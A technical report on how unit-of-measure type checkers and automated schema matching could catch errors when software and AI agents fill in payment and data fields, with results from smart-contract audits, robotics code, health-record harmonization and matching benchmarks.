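| Raise to a power | Multiply the exponents by the power | Meters squared: (0, 2, 0) |
| Add, subtract or compare | The exponents must match | Meters + seconds: rejected |
| Convert | Both units must have the same dimension | Feet to meters: allowed. Feet to seconds: rejected |

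Meters and feet are both lengths, but a checker can treat them as separate base units. It then represents each unit as a pair of exponents, the first for meters and the second for feet, so a meter is (1, 0) and a foot is (0, 1). Because these pairs differ, the checker rejects 3 meters + 3 feet before the program runs. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small programming language that works this way. The programmer has to convert one of the lengths explicitly, and converting the meters to feet gives a sum of 12.84 feet.

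A checker that tracks only dimensions would accept the sum, because both quantities are lengths. It would also have accepted the Mars Climate Orbiter's pound-seconds in place of newton-seconds, because both measure impulse.

### Changing the size of a unit

Kennedy showed in a thesis that a program that passes the check can't make a dimension error while it runs. Kennedy (1997), in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure*, later proved that the program's behavior also doesn't depend on how large the units are. For example, a squaring function given 3 kilograms returns 9. A kilogram is about 2.2 pounds, so the same mass is 6.6 pounds, and the function returns 43.56, which is 9 × 2.2². Kennedy showed that every function that accepts a quantity in any unit *u* and returns one in *u*² must scale in this way, whatever its code does.

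For payments, this means a program that totals a bill gives the same total whether its inputs are all in dollars or all in cents. It also means a spending check such as `amount > 100` fails type checking, because 100 has no unit. The programmer has to write 100 dollars or 100 cents.

Kennedy's language has no unit conversions. Converting meters to feet requires the relative sizes of the two units, and by the theorem, nothing in the program can depend on those. Allen adds conversions and works out how they weaken the guarantee. A program with conversions still gives equivalent results if every unit of length changes by the same factor, because the ratios between the units stay the same, but the results may differ if the meter changes and the foot doesn't. Requiring the same factor for every unit of length is the weakest possible condition, since any other change breaks at least one conversion.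 The guarantee also excludes programs with a fixed quantity, such as a 5-meter limit, written into their code.

Allen gives a procedure for finding how much a wrong conversion factor would affect a program's answer. If a program converts meters to feet and back again, the factors cancel, and even a badly wrong factor doesn't change the answer. If it converts only one way, the error carries over to the answer, and the procedure reports the ratio meter/foot. The procedure gives no result in some cases, such as when a program adds a converted length to one that was already in feet, because a wrong factor would distort only part of the sum. Allen proved these results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proofs.

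An agent that converts dollars to cents for a payment converts one way, so its answer is only as good as the factor.

### Yards and feet

In Allen's language, the factors come from declarations, and the checker tests whether they agree. Suppose a programmer declares

yard = 3 feet, foot = 0.3048 meters, yard = 0.9 meters.

The last declaration contains a typing error. A direct conversion makes a yard 0.9 meters, but going through feet makes it 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144 meters. To find such conflicts, the checker looks for combinations of declarations in which all the units cancel. Here, (yard/foot) × (foot/meter) ÷ (yard/meter) leaves no unit, so the factors should multiply to 1. They give

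3 × 0.3048 ÷ 0.9 = 1.016,

and the checker rejects the declarations. With 0.9144 in place of 0.9, the result is exactly 1. Allen proved that declarations are consistent if and only if every such combination gives 1. The checker also rejects a program that declares feet and meters as lengths but never gives a factor between them.

Consistent factors can still be wrong. If the programmer had also typed 0.3 for the foot, 3 × 0.3 ÷ 0.9 would equal 1, and the checker would accept lengths that are 1.6% too short.

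Many practical systems don't check the values of conversion factors. F#, a programming language with built-in units, checks a factor's unit but, according to Allen, not its value, so a programmer who typed 3.82084 feet per meter instead of 3.28084 would get no warning. Another checker, Osprey, does compare factors with known values, and it caught a program that used 1,682 meters to the mile instead of about 1,609.

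### Exchange rates

Allen compares the table of unit sizes to a table of exchange rates. But real exchange rates seldom agree exactly, because banks round them, quote them at different times and add a margin. Suppose an agent looks up these rates:

1 US dollar = 0.90 euros, 1 euro = 1.60 Canadian dollars, 1 US dollar = 1.45 Canadian dollars.

Converting $1 through euros gives 0.90 × 1.60 = 1.44 Canadian dollars, while the direct rate gives 1.45, so $50 becomes 72.00 or 72.50 Canadian dollars depending on the route. The test used for yards and feet, which requires exact agreement, would reject this table even though nobody made a mistake.

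One solution is to store a single rate for each currency against a reference currency and derive the others. The derived rates are always consistent with each other, but they may not be the rates at which anyone will trade. At a currency desk, a US dollar might sell for 1.44 Canadian dollars and cost 1.46 to buy back. Converting US$50 to Canadian dollars and back would then return US$49.32, whereas converting meters to feet and back returns the original length.

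For payments it is probably better to treat each currency as its own dimension and each rate as an ordinary quantity with a unit. The calculation is then

50 USD × 1.45 CAD/USD = 72.50 CAD.

If a programmer mistakenly divides by the rate, the result is 34.48 USD²/CAD, and the checker rejects it. Because the rate is an input, the program contains no conversion between currencies, so Kennedy's original theorem applies. Dollars and cents can still share a dimension, since the factor of 100 never changes. The checker can't detect last week's rate or a rate with a digit missing, because both have the right unit.

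Programmers sometimes treat two currencies as one dimension on purpose. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, a guide from the software security company Trail of Bits, explains that adding amounts of two different tokens is normally meaningless, like adding distance to time. Some exchanges do it anyway for tokens designed to keep nearly equal values. If one token loses its value, the formula still passes the type check, but the sum is wrong.

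### Moonwell's missing factor

Moonwell's loss came from a price formula that left out a multiplication, the kind of error these rules are meant to find. The hardest part of applying them is reading the labels, because a price feed's name puts the units in reverse order. Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, the public listing for a feed of this ratio, gives cbETH as the base asset, the one being priced, and ETH as the quote asset. So "cbETH/ETH" means ether per cbETH, and its unit as a fraction is ETH/cbETH. Likewise, "ETH/USD" means dollars per ether.

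| Quantity | USD | ETH | cbETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether per cbETH, about 1.12 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dollars per ether, about 1,960 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Product, about 2,200 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unit the contracts needed | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The ether cancels and leaves dollars per cbETH. Without the second factor, the exponents are (0, 1, −1), which don't match the unit the contracts needed, so a checker would have rejected the formula. It would also have rejected a formula that divided by the ether price or multiplied by the dollar price of bitcoin.

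It is less certain that a checker would have had the labels it needed. Rekt describes the fault as one wrong configuration in a routine upgrade, so a tool that read only the contracts' code might have missed it. Solidity, the usual language for such contracts, has no types for units, and a price feed returns a plain whole number. Somebody would have had to copy "quote asset: ETH" from the listing into the configuration, or write a script to do it, which would have been a small job compared with the loss.

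Labels for digital tokens also need a scale. Trail of Bits recommends the comment style of one project, Reserve Protocol, which labels a price `D27{UoA/tok}`, meaning units of account per token with 27 decimal places. Arithmetic changes the scale much as it changes the units. Multiplying two numbers that each have 18 decimal places gives one with 36, so the programmer has to divide by 10¹⁸ to get back to 18.

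### An amount in cents

Suppose a payment tool declares that `amount` is in cents, perhaps with a unit annotation like those Vasters proposes. A buyer wants to pay $50. In a typed program, the price has the unit dollars and the tool accepts only cents, so the checker rejects `pay(price)`. If the programmer adds a conversion, the tool receives 5000.

But an agent usually sends JSON, in which 50 is only a number. The checker then has one label, the tool's, and nothing to compare it with. For a real check, the agent has to send its own unit:

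| Agent sends | Tool declares | Result for a $50 payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Cents | Pays 50 cents |
| 50 dollars | Cents | Rejected, or converted to 5000 |
| 50 cents | Cents | Pays 50 cents |
| 5000 cents | Cents | Pays $50 |
| 50 dollars | Nothing | No check is possible |

Asking the agent for a unit helps more if it copies the unit from the principal's request than if it reads the schema first and writes "cents" because the tool requires cents. In Li and Cai's log, the agent put yuan into a dollar field. A checker would have stopped this if the number had kept the label "yuan" from the user's message.

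The check should be more reliable when a value moves from one tool to another without the model rewriting it. Suppose a shop's tool returns a price labelled in dollars, and the agent's code passes it to a payment tool whose input is declared in cents. The developers of the two tools wrote these labels, so the model can't get them wrong.

### Half of the accounting bugs

The main studies of unit checkers looked for mistakes in program code, where a checker can follow a value from one line to the next. None tested agents' tool calls. In the study closest to payments, *Towards Finding Accounting Errors in Smart Contracts*, Zhang (2024) built a checker called ScType.

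ScType gives each variable three labels: its token, its scaling factor and its financial meaning, such as a price, a fee or a user's balance. The person running it labels a few variables by hand, and the software works out the rest and checks every operation. In one real contract, which exchanged users' dollar tokens for a token that represents ether, the code added the contract's fee to the user's balance instead of subtracting it. Both amounts were in the same token, so checking ordinary units would not have revealed the mistake. ScType found it because its rules don't allow adding a fee to a user's balance.

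Zhang tested ScType on 57 known accounting bugs in 29 projects:

| Result | Bugs | Share of all 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Not type errors, such as purely mathematical mistakes | 24 | 42% |
| Type errors that ScType caught | 29 | 51% |
| Type errors that ScType missed | 4 | 7% |

ScType caught 87.9% of the type errors, but only about half of the accounting bugs. According to Zhang's slides, it also raised 11 false alarms, so 29 of its 40 warnings were correct. Somebody has to read each warning. That is reasonable before launching a contract, but it would be annoying for an agent's payments if more than a quarter of the warnings were false.

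These results are good by the field's standards. In a slightly larger test, Zhang found 31 bugs with ScType, while leading existing tools found 5. Zhang also ran it on a large project in an auditing contest and found 6 new bugs, 4 of which could have led directly to losses. Human review isn't a reliable substitute. Zhang cites Uranium Finance, which lost tens of millions of dollars because of two extra zeros in a calculation that had passed several rounds of auditing.

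The 51% covers all three labels together, so it doesn't show how many bugs the token and scale labels would catch on their own. The bugs also come from code that people wrote and audited, and an agent's mistakes may be different. Putting dollars in a cents field is only a scale error, and a checker should catch nearly all such errors if the value and the field are both labeled correctly.

### Labels from a language model

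Somebody has to supply the labels. Zhang describes this work as limited and says the labels are usually clear from variable names and project descriptions. But Zhang and Zhang, in *Detecting Bugs with Substantial Monetary Consequences by LLM and Rule-based Reasoning*, call ScType's labelling extensive and say it often requires a deep understanding of the code.

Their tool, ABAuditor, uses a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to assign one of six financial meanings to each variable that enters the program. It then checks for bugs using 119 fixed rules. When the rules find a possible bug, the tool gives the model the chain of reasoning and prompts it to check whether a label was wrong. This step reduced the false-positive rate by 54.5%.

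GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels agreed with human ones 75.6% of the time. ABAuditor still found 19 of the 21 bugs its rules could cover, probably in part because many wrong labels don't affect the faulty line. That was 48% of the 40 bugs in the full set, close to ScType's 51%. Both sets draw on the same earlier study of contract bugs and probably overlap, so the similar rates are weaker evidence than independent results would be. Newer models would presumably label more accurately than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was old by late 2026.

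Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* describes a plugin, released in March 2026, that works in a similar way. In four phases, a language model lists the base units that the program needs, writes unit labels into the code, extends them to functions that call each other, and reports mismatches. Some of the first labels may be guesses, which the plugin tries to correct before it reports anything.

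Trail of Bits tested the plugin on dimensional errors from several of its audits, with 10 runs per program. On average, the plugin found 93% of the errors, while a plain prompt found 50%. The plugin's results varied less between samples, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 20 for the plain prompt. This suggests that a model is better at labelling quantities than at searching for bugs directly.

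The right comparison for the 93% is ScType's 87.9%, not its 51%, because the test contained only dimensional errors. Trail of Bits hasn't published the audits or given a false-positive rate. Without that rate, nobody outside the company can tell how useful the warnings are, since a tool that flagged every line would find 100% of the errors. The company also says it doesn't expect the plugin to find every dimensional error.

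### Robots and weather models

Engineers have used unit checkers on physical systems for longer. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) describes a tool that checks robot code without asking programmers to label units. Many robots use the same libraries, whose documentation gives the units of values such as speed and force. The researchers spent three or four days recording the units of 246 such values, and the tool then tracked those units through the code of any robot that used the libraries.

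The researchers ran the tool on 213 open-source systems, with more than 900,000 lines of code, and found inconsistencies in 11% of the systems. When the tool had units for every part of an expression, 40 of its 46 warnings were correct. When some units were unknown, only 64 of 171 were correct. The researchers couldn't say how many errors the tool missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), who built a successor, noted that the original tool assigned units to only a small fraction of the variables programmers had defined.

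The 11% includes code that may have been harmless. Of the 40 correct high-confidence warnings, 33 were about a variable that held different units at different times, which may be untidy but harmless. Another 5 were about adding incompatible units, and 2 were about comparing them. When Ore and colleagues showed eight examples to ten robotics researchers, the researchers called the code problematic in 56% of their answers, said "maybe" in 34% and said it wasn't problematic in 10%.

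Some of the errors were serious, though, and hard to find by testing. *Artifact (software + dataset) for "Phys"* describes one in a distance formula. The programmer meant to write the square root of *x*² + *y*² but wrote the square root of *x*² + *y* + *y*. This adds square meters to meters, which a checker rejects. A test with *y* = 2 would have passed, because 2 + 2 and 2² are both 4.

Scientific code has similar errors. Allen cites a checker that found one in a widely used weather model. An equation meant to convert grams to micrograms multiplied by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, so the result was a trillion times too small.

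Few programmers use languages or libraries with built-in units. None of the 213 robotics systems used F# or a similar language, and only three used a well-known units library for C++.

### The six incidents with labels

In five of the six documented incidents, the intended unit and the applied unit were different, so a checker could have caught the error if both sides had labelled the value:

| Case | Intended | Applied | What the checker would have needed |
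|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Tokens | Tokens | A finer type than the unit |
| Moonwell | Dollars per cbETH | Ether per cbETH | A label on the price feed |
| Bithumb | Won | Bitcoin | The payout plan, with its currency |
| Citigroup | Dollars | Index units | A unit typed by the trader |
| San Francisco hospital | Milligrams | Milligrams per kilogram | A unit typed by the doctor |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Newton-seconds | Pound-seconds | A unit in the file |

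Few of these labels were available. At Citigroup and the hospital, the trader and the doctor each typed a number without a unit, and the field determined the unit. Each system then used that unit consistently, so a type checker inside either one would have found no error. The same problem arises when an agent puts a number without a unit into a tool call.

### Which gaps finer types can close

Lobstar Wilde confused its whole balance with its latest purchase. Both were amounts of the same token, but a program could give them separate types, as ScType does with its financial meanings, and prevent one from being used as the other. The approach also works for angles in degrees and radians, which are both plain ratios in physics. Ore and colleagues' tool treats radians as a separate unit when it checks additions, so a program can't add them to other kinds of number.

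A finer type might also have caught the double fee in *Bank-World*. ABAuditor has a rule against applying a fee to a balance that already has one deducted. A bank could label a credit as "after fee" and reject a second processing fee for the same return. The label would have to stay with the credit across tool calls, and the rule would need exceptions for customers who owe two fees.

Type checking can also catch some swapped fields. If a courier's tool has separate types for pickup and delivery addresses, software can reject a swap, as long as each address had its type before the agent handled it. If the agent reads both addresses in a chat message and labels them itself, it can swap the labels, and the addresses will still pass the check.

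Pure counts need units of their own, such as "item" or "box". Trail of Bits found a related bug in a contract from CAP Labs. A function expected an amount, but the code gave it the token's number of decimal places. Suppose that number is 18 and each share is worth 1.05 tokens. The function converts 18 to 18.9 and rounds down to 18, so the calculated price ignores the 5% gain. A normal compiler accepts the call because both values are whole numbers, but a checker that separates counts from token amounts would reject it.

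Temperature doesn't fit the exponent method, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires adding 32 as well as multiplying by 9/5. A checker that only multiplied would convert the clinic's 5 °C to 9 °F, which is about −13 °C. Allen leaves such scales to future work. The usual remedy is to have one type for temperatures and another for differences between them. A setting of 5 °C then converts to 41 °F, while a rise of 5 °C converts to a rise of 9 °F. Even without converting, a checker could treat Celsius and Fahrenheit settings as unrelated types and reject the refrigerator command, if both the agent and the controller declared their scale.

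Other errors keep the right type throughout. *NumScout* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) studied rounding problems in smart contracts. In one example, a contract requires a payment of more than 3 ether. A user sends 3.5, but the contract divides by 1 ether and drops the fraction, leaving 3, which isn't more than 3, so the user can't buy anything. A unit checker would accept all the units in this example. The paper's tool reported at least one of five such defects in 1,774 of 6,617 contracts, and about 90% of the warnings in a sample were correct.

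Finer types also can't correct a label that was wrong from the start. The air conditioner on the Home Assistant forum sent a Celsius temperature labeled as Fahrenheit, and a checker would have accepted it. The documentation for a price contract from Morpho, a lending service, lists correct decimals among the assumptions that the person setting it up must meet. If that person enters 18 for a token with 6 decimal places, every later calculation can have consistent types and the wrong scale.

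The most common gap is probably a tool with no declared unit. A checker then has to get the unit from the description, if there is one. A language model could read "payment amount in cents" and add the label, much as the Trail of Bits plugin does for code. But many of the parameters that Li and colleagues audited had no description, so the model would have to guess their units. If it guessed dollars for a field that takes cents, the checker would approve a payment of 50 for a $50 purchase. Blocking payments through any tool with no stated unit would be safer, but it would rule out many of the tools agents use now.

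## Can automated schema matching tell which fields correspond?

A type checker can compare two labels only after someone has decided which fields in the two data formats stand for the same thing. When an agent reads an invoice and fills in a payment tool's fields, it makes that decision itself. Database researchers have worked on this task, which they call schema matching, since the 1980s, and the best current systems pair most fields correctly. But a correct pair can still lead to a wrong payment, because many matchers don't supply the formula for converting one field into the other.

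Rahm and Bernstein (2001), in *A survey of approaches to automatic schema matching*, treat the pairs and the formulas as separate parts of the answer. A matcher takes two schemas and returns a list of pairs, and each pair can come with a "mapping expression" that relates the two sides. In one of their examples, the fields `Price` and `Tax` in one schema together match `Cost` in another:

Cost = Price × (1 + Tax/100).

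This formula treats tax as a percentage. If the first schema stored tax as an amount of money, the same fields would still match, but the formula would be Cost = Price + Tax. Such formulas are hard to find automatically, so Rahm and Bernstein, like earlier researchers, mostly left them out of their survey.

### Names, types, values and structure

A matcher usually gives every possible pair of fields a score between 0 and 1. The simplest evidence is the fields' names. Software can expand abbreviations (`CName` becomes "customer name"), look up synonyms and compare spellings. It can also compare the fields' written descriptions. Names mislead when one word has two meanings, such as "line", which can mean a line of business or a row of an order.

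Data types rule out some pairs, such as a date and a price, but many fields share a type. Sample values can help tell those apart, since a column full of `USD` and `EUR` almost certainly holds currencies. Numbers are less distinctive. *Leveraging Foundation Language Models (FLMs) for Automated Cohort Extraction* (2024) matched two hospital databases on values alone, and the method confused patient numbers with the numbers of lab tests and nursing notes because all were whole numbers. Adding information about which columns appeared together in a table corrected these errors.

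The last clue is where a field sits in the schema's structure. A field called `name` inside a group called `author` probably matches `AuthorName`, and a `line` inside an `Order` is probably a row of the order.

### Matching an invoice to a payment tool

Suppose an invoice has the fields `total`, `tax` and `currency`, with the values 50.00, 4.00 and USD. The payment tool has `amount_minor`, `fee` and `ccy`. Only `currency` and `ccy` can be matched by name, since "ccy" is a common abbreviation. The data types distinguish the currency from the numbers but don't show whether `total` corresponds to `amount_minor` or `fee`.

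Comparing values could make the matching worse when the fields use different units. Suppose past invoices had totals of 20 to 120 dollars, and the tool's log shows amounts of 2,000 to 12,000 cents and fees of 88 to 378 cents. A program that compared only the numbers would pair `total` with `fee` rather than with the amount, because those two ranges overlap.

Suppose the matcher combines all its evidence into these invented scores:

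| | `amount_minor` | `fee` | `ccy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| `tax` | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| `currency` | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Taking the highest score in each row would match both `total` and `tax` to `amount_minor`. If each field may have only one partner, the matcher can choose the assignment with the highest summed score. Pairing `total` with `amount_minor`, `tax` with `fee` and `currency` with `ccy` gives 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.90 = 2.05. Swapping the partners of `total` and `tax` gives 1.85, and the other four assignments score lower.

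*Towards Scalable Schema Mapping using Large Language Models* (2025) describes another way to choose. A language model matches the fields in both directions, and a program then looks for a stable matching, in which no two fields would both be better matched with each other than with the partners they have. This method gives the same answer here.

Two of the three pairs are right. The matcher paired `tax` with `fee` only because they were the fields left over. The fee is presumably what the payment company charges, and the invoice's total already includes the tax, so `tax` should have no match. If the tool adds the fee to the amount, the buyer pays the tax twice.

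The pair of `total` and `amount_minor` is correct but incomplete. It needs the formula

amount_minor = total × 10^*e*,

where *e* is the currency's exponent, 2 for dollars. Without the formula, the tool pays 50 cents. A benchmark that checks only the pairs would still give the matcher full marks for this one.

### What language models changed

Older matchers needed a dictionary to connect "employee ID" with "staff number", but a language model can connect them without one. *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey of data preparation, describes several ways to use language models for matching. Some systems prompt a model to match the schemas, some also supply information retrieved from elsewhere, and some fine-tune a model for the task. Others use a small model to shortlist possible matches and a larger one to choose among them.

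*Matchmaker* (2024) shortlists target fields in two ways. A program finds fields whose descriptions resemble the source field's, and a language model suggests others after reasoning about the whole target schema. The model then trims the list and treats the remaining fields as a multiple-choice question, with "none of the above" as an option, giving each option a confidence from 0 to 100. The system saves its own best-rated runs and shows them to the model as examples to improve later answers.

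The older kinds of evidence are still useful. In JevNexus, the matcher presented in *Correspondences as Decisions* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model considers up to 20 candidates for each field and gives a probability *d* that each one is a match. An ordinary program calculates a second score, *h*, from the names and sample values. The combined score is

*f* = 0.4*d* + 0.6*h*.

If *d* and *h* favor different candidates and the top two combined scores are within 0.02, another model compares the top three candidates. This happened for only 5.7% of fields. Without the name and value scores, the share of fields with a correct first answer fell from 92.5% to 88.8%, averaged over all test cases.

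A model may also need a field's neighbors to match it correctly. In *ConStruM*, Chen, Zhang and Jagadish (2026) give the example of `CHARTTIME`, a hospital database field that could match either the time of an observation or the time somebody recorded it. The neighboring field `STORETIME` holds the time of recording, so `CHARTTIME` must hold the time of the observation.

In one study, GPT-5.4 made 415 decisions about easily confused fields from two long-running US surveys. It chose correctly 51.6% of the time when it saw only the source field and the candidates. Giving it both complete schemas raised this to 84.3%, and giving it selected context, with summaries of the surrounding fields and notes on how similar fields differed, raised it to 95.4%. The researchers picked these fields because they were confusing, so 51.6% isn't a typical accuracy. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gained much less from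 the selected context. On one of the surveys it improved from 40.9% to 48.8%, while GPT-5.4 improved from 54% to 100%.

Payment tools have lookalikes too. A field called `amount` is easier to interpret if the agent can also see one called `amount_before_fee`.

### Benchmark results

*Valentine* (2020) gave researchers a common way to compare matchers. It defined four matching scenarios, included working versions of well-known methods and offered a procedure for fabricating test data. The JevNexus researchers used five of its dataset families and added GDC, a set of cancer research tables that all have to match the same 736-column schema. There were 561 cases in total. This table gives the share of fields for which the first answer was right:

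| Dataset | COMA++, a traditional matcher | Magneto, which uses a language model to rank candidates | JevNexus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magellan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TPC-DI | 96.3% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| WikiData | 94.6% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| OpenData | 89.1% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| ChEMBL | 84.7% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
| GDC | 50.7% | 65.7% | 72.5% |

On the first three datasets, a traditional matcher does about as well as the newer ones. The biggest difference is on GDC, where the language models have far more candidates to tell apart. But JevNexus's shortlist for GDC left out 16.6% of the correct pairs, so its later steps couldn't choose them. Averaged over the six datasets, JevNexus's lead over Magneto wasn't statistically significant, but it took 16 seconds per case, compared with Magneto's 123.

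A payment tool with ten fields is closer in size to the easier datasets, but results varied a good deal in a newer test that includes financial software. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) tested a matcher on 41 tasks with 3,162 scored fields. By default, the matcher assigned each source table to one target table and searched only that table and the tables linked to it. On average, it was right for 75.7% of the fields in a task. Searching every table raised this to 83.1%.

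Neither searching only the assigned table nor searching every table worked for all fields. In data from Zuora, a billing service, the matcher paired `home_currency` correctly only when limited to the assigned table. When it searched every table, it chose a field with the same name in another one. The limited search failed on `invoice_number` because the correct match was outside the assigned table. Kirlik and colleagues therefore ran both searches and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, choose when the answers differed, which happened for 26% of fields. Accuracy rose to 91.5%, at a cost of about one cent per field.

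On the tasks closest to payments, this version was right for 97.7% of fields with Zuora, 91.5% with the accounting program Xero, 90.1% for a set of accounts receivable, 84.3% with QuickBooks and 83.3% with Stripe. The QuickBooks figure comes from only 17 fields. All the tasks involved matching database tables, not an agent's tool calls.

In 13 of the 41 tasks, a correct answer could be a rule, such as joining two fields, and it counted only if both the rule and its inputs were right. In the other 28, every correct answer was a single field, so a missing conversion couldn't lower the score. Kirlik and colleagues don't report results for unit conversions separately, and their system proposes rules without running them.

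### Health records

Hospitals that want to combine their data often convert it to OMOP, a common format for health records. Two of these conversions have become standard tests of schema matching. One starts from MIMIC-III, a database of real intensive-care records, and the other from the format of Synthea, a program that generates records for imaginary patients.

| System | MIMIC-III to OMOP | Synthea to OMOP |
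|---|---|---|
| SMAT, trained on labelled matches | 10.9% | 44.9% |
| ReMatch, with GPT-4 | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| *Matchmaker*, with GPT-4 | 62.2% | 70.2% |
| A reconstruction of Matchmaker with context from Chen and colleagues | 61.9% | 68.4% |
| Two searches and a judge, from Kirlik and colleagues | 67.3% | 95.6% |

The first two rows come from the *Matchmaker* paper. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because *Matchmaker* and ReMatch were also scored on fields with no match in OMOP, while the last two rows leave such fields out. The Synthea test is small, with 38 scored fields in the newest studies.

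Still, the best MIMIC-III result in the table rose by only five points between 2024 and late 2026, even though models improved a great deal in that time. The context that nearly doubled GPT-5.4's accuracy on the survey fields made no significant difference on MIMIC-III. Both tests have the same target format, so much of the difficulty must come from the hospital's own fields. Rahm and Bernstein anticipated this in 2001, when they argued that full automation is generally impossible because most schemas depend on meanings that are not formally recorded, and often not written down at all. They proposed that software suggest matches for a person to accept, reject or change.

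### Units inside matched fields

Even after hospitals agree on fields, their units can differ. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* examined lab results in the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US collection of health records. The data, already in OMOP format, contained more than 3.1 billion records from 55 contributors. The researchers chose 52 variables relevant to COVID-19 and tried to convert each to a standard unit. 41% of contributors' records had no unit.

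If a contributor had left out the unit for every result of a test, the researchers compared its values with those from all contributors. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = max |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)|,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of one group's values at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) is the same for the other group. Suppose 95% of known body weights in kilograms are at or below 130, but only 20% of one hospital's unlabelled weights are. The gap at 130 is 0.75, so the hospital probably didn't use kilograms. If the gap almost disappears when a program treats the numbers as pounds and converts them, pounds is a good guess.

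With this method, the researchers inferred units for 78.2% of the records that lacked them, including any records given the wrong unit. If 41% of the whole collection originally lacked units, about 9% of records still had none. For tests without missing units, the researchers harmonized 88.1% of the values.

Other medical databases have similar gaps. *A semi-supervised approach for rapidly creating clinical biomarker phenotypes* reports that one supplier of English primary-care records to UK Biobank, a large health study, provides a single number with no unit. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* describes a kidney disease study whose sources used up to six units for creatinine. Researchers assigned some unknown units from the distribution of values. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* cites missing or inconsistent units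 in up to 14% of lab records in some systems. N3C looks unusually bad by comparison, though the studies may count differently.

Recorded units can also cause problems. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* found that German university hospitals wrote the same unit as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL^−1", and that the values didn't always fit the units given. The spelling differences are easier to handle than the mismatched values. In *Identifying the Units of Measurement in Tabular Data*, Ceritli and Williams (2021) built a program that converts entries such as "5.2 l" and "7 pints" to a standard form, but it works only when the entries include unit symbols.

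Newer methods also use the rest of a patient's record. Truveta (2026), a health-data company, reports that its model inferred most units of weight, height and temperature with 99–100% accuracy, but meters with only 83%. Body temperature is an easy case because a normal reading is about 37 in Celsius and 98.6 in Fahrenheit, which are too far apart to confuse.

Blood sugar is a harder case. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* describes a cleaning rule that treated a recorded glucose value of 45 as 4.5 millimoles per liter with a missing decimal point, and converted it to 81 milligrams per deciliter, a normal result. That was probably right for routine records of women with acne. But the value could also have meant 45 milligrams per deciliter, which is dangerously low. In an emergency department, the same rule could make the results of the patients who most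 need help look normal.

This approach works less well for payments than for lab tests, because prices vary much more than most measurements of the human body. An agent using a new tool may also have no earlier values to compare. A long payment history might help, since thousands of whole numbers ending in 99 would suggest prices in cents, but it would not help much in telling US cents from Canadian cents.

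### Ten fields at once

Matching accuracy is usually reported per field, but a single mismatched field can make a payment go wrong. If a matcher matches each field correctly with probability *p* and the errors are independent, it matches all *n* fields correctly with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% per field, it matches all ten fields in a ten-field record correctly 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

| Accuracy per field | Three fields all right | Ten fields all right |
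|---|---|---|
| 67.3% (MIMIC-III, newest result) | 30% | 2% |
| 91.5% (average of the 41 tasks) | 77% | 41% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% |

To get all ten fields right 95% of the time, the matcher would need an accuracy of 0.95^(1/10), or about 99.5% per field.

Matching errors often aren't independent. Kirlik and colleagues ran one task three times with the same settings and scored 70.2%, 70.2% and 85.7%, because the matcher had assigned a single table differently. When errors cluster in the same payments, more payments have none. If each field is matched correctly 95% of the time, the chance of getting ten fields right is 95% if all the errors coincide and 50% if no two ever do. The 60% figure, which assumes independent errors, is near the low end of that range.

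These figures cover only the pairing. If two of the ten fields are amounts and the agent converts each correctly 97% of the time, the 60% falls to about 56%.

It also matters whether the agent matches the fields afresh for each payment or a developer saves one mapping and reuses it. With fresh matching, errors are scattered across payments and hard to trace. A saved mapping repeats any error in every payment, but a person only has to check it once and then again whenever one of the schemas changes.

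### Leaving a field unmatched

The usual accuracy figures leave out fields like the invoice's `tax`, which have no correct partner. Kirlik and colleagues tested a matcher on two tasks with many such fields. One was a company's move to new business software, in which 379 labelled fields had a match and 698 didn't. The matcher was right for 98.9% of the fields that had a match. But with an answer for every field, only about 375 of its 1,077 answers were right, a precision of 35%.

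They then let the matcher leave out any field whose confidence was below a cutoff. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 when both are perfect:

| Task | Always answers | Cutoff chosen on the other task | Its own best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business software | 51.7 | 81.0 | 93.4 |
| MIMIC-III to OMOP | 53.2 | 49.2 | 67.9 |

Leaving fields out helped a lot when the cutoff was right for the task. But the best cutoff was 0.65 for one task and 0.45 for the other, and on MIMIC-III, using the other task's cutoff gave worse results than using no cutoff. Finding the best cutoff for a task requires fields whose correct matches are already known, which an agent won't have for a tool it has never used.

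Confidence scores are somewhat informative. When Kirlik and colleagues chose between their two searches by confidence alone, accuracy reached 87.4%, compared with 83.1% for the better search. But in the `home_currency` example, the wrong answer scored higher (0.726) than the right one (0.699). The JevNexus results also suggest that scores may not be comparable between fields, though the researchers haven't tested this directly. If they aren't comparable, no single cutoff would suit every field in even one payment tool.

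A cutoff would be easier to set if the scores were calibrated, so that answers given with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) found no earlier research on calibrating language models for the closely related task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing.

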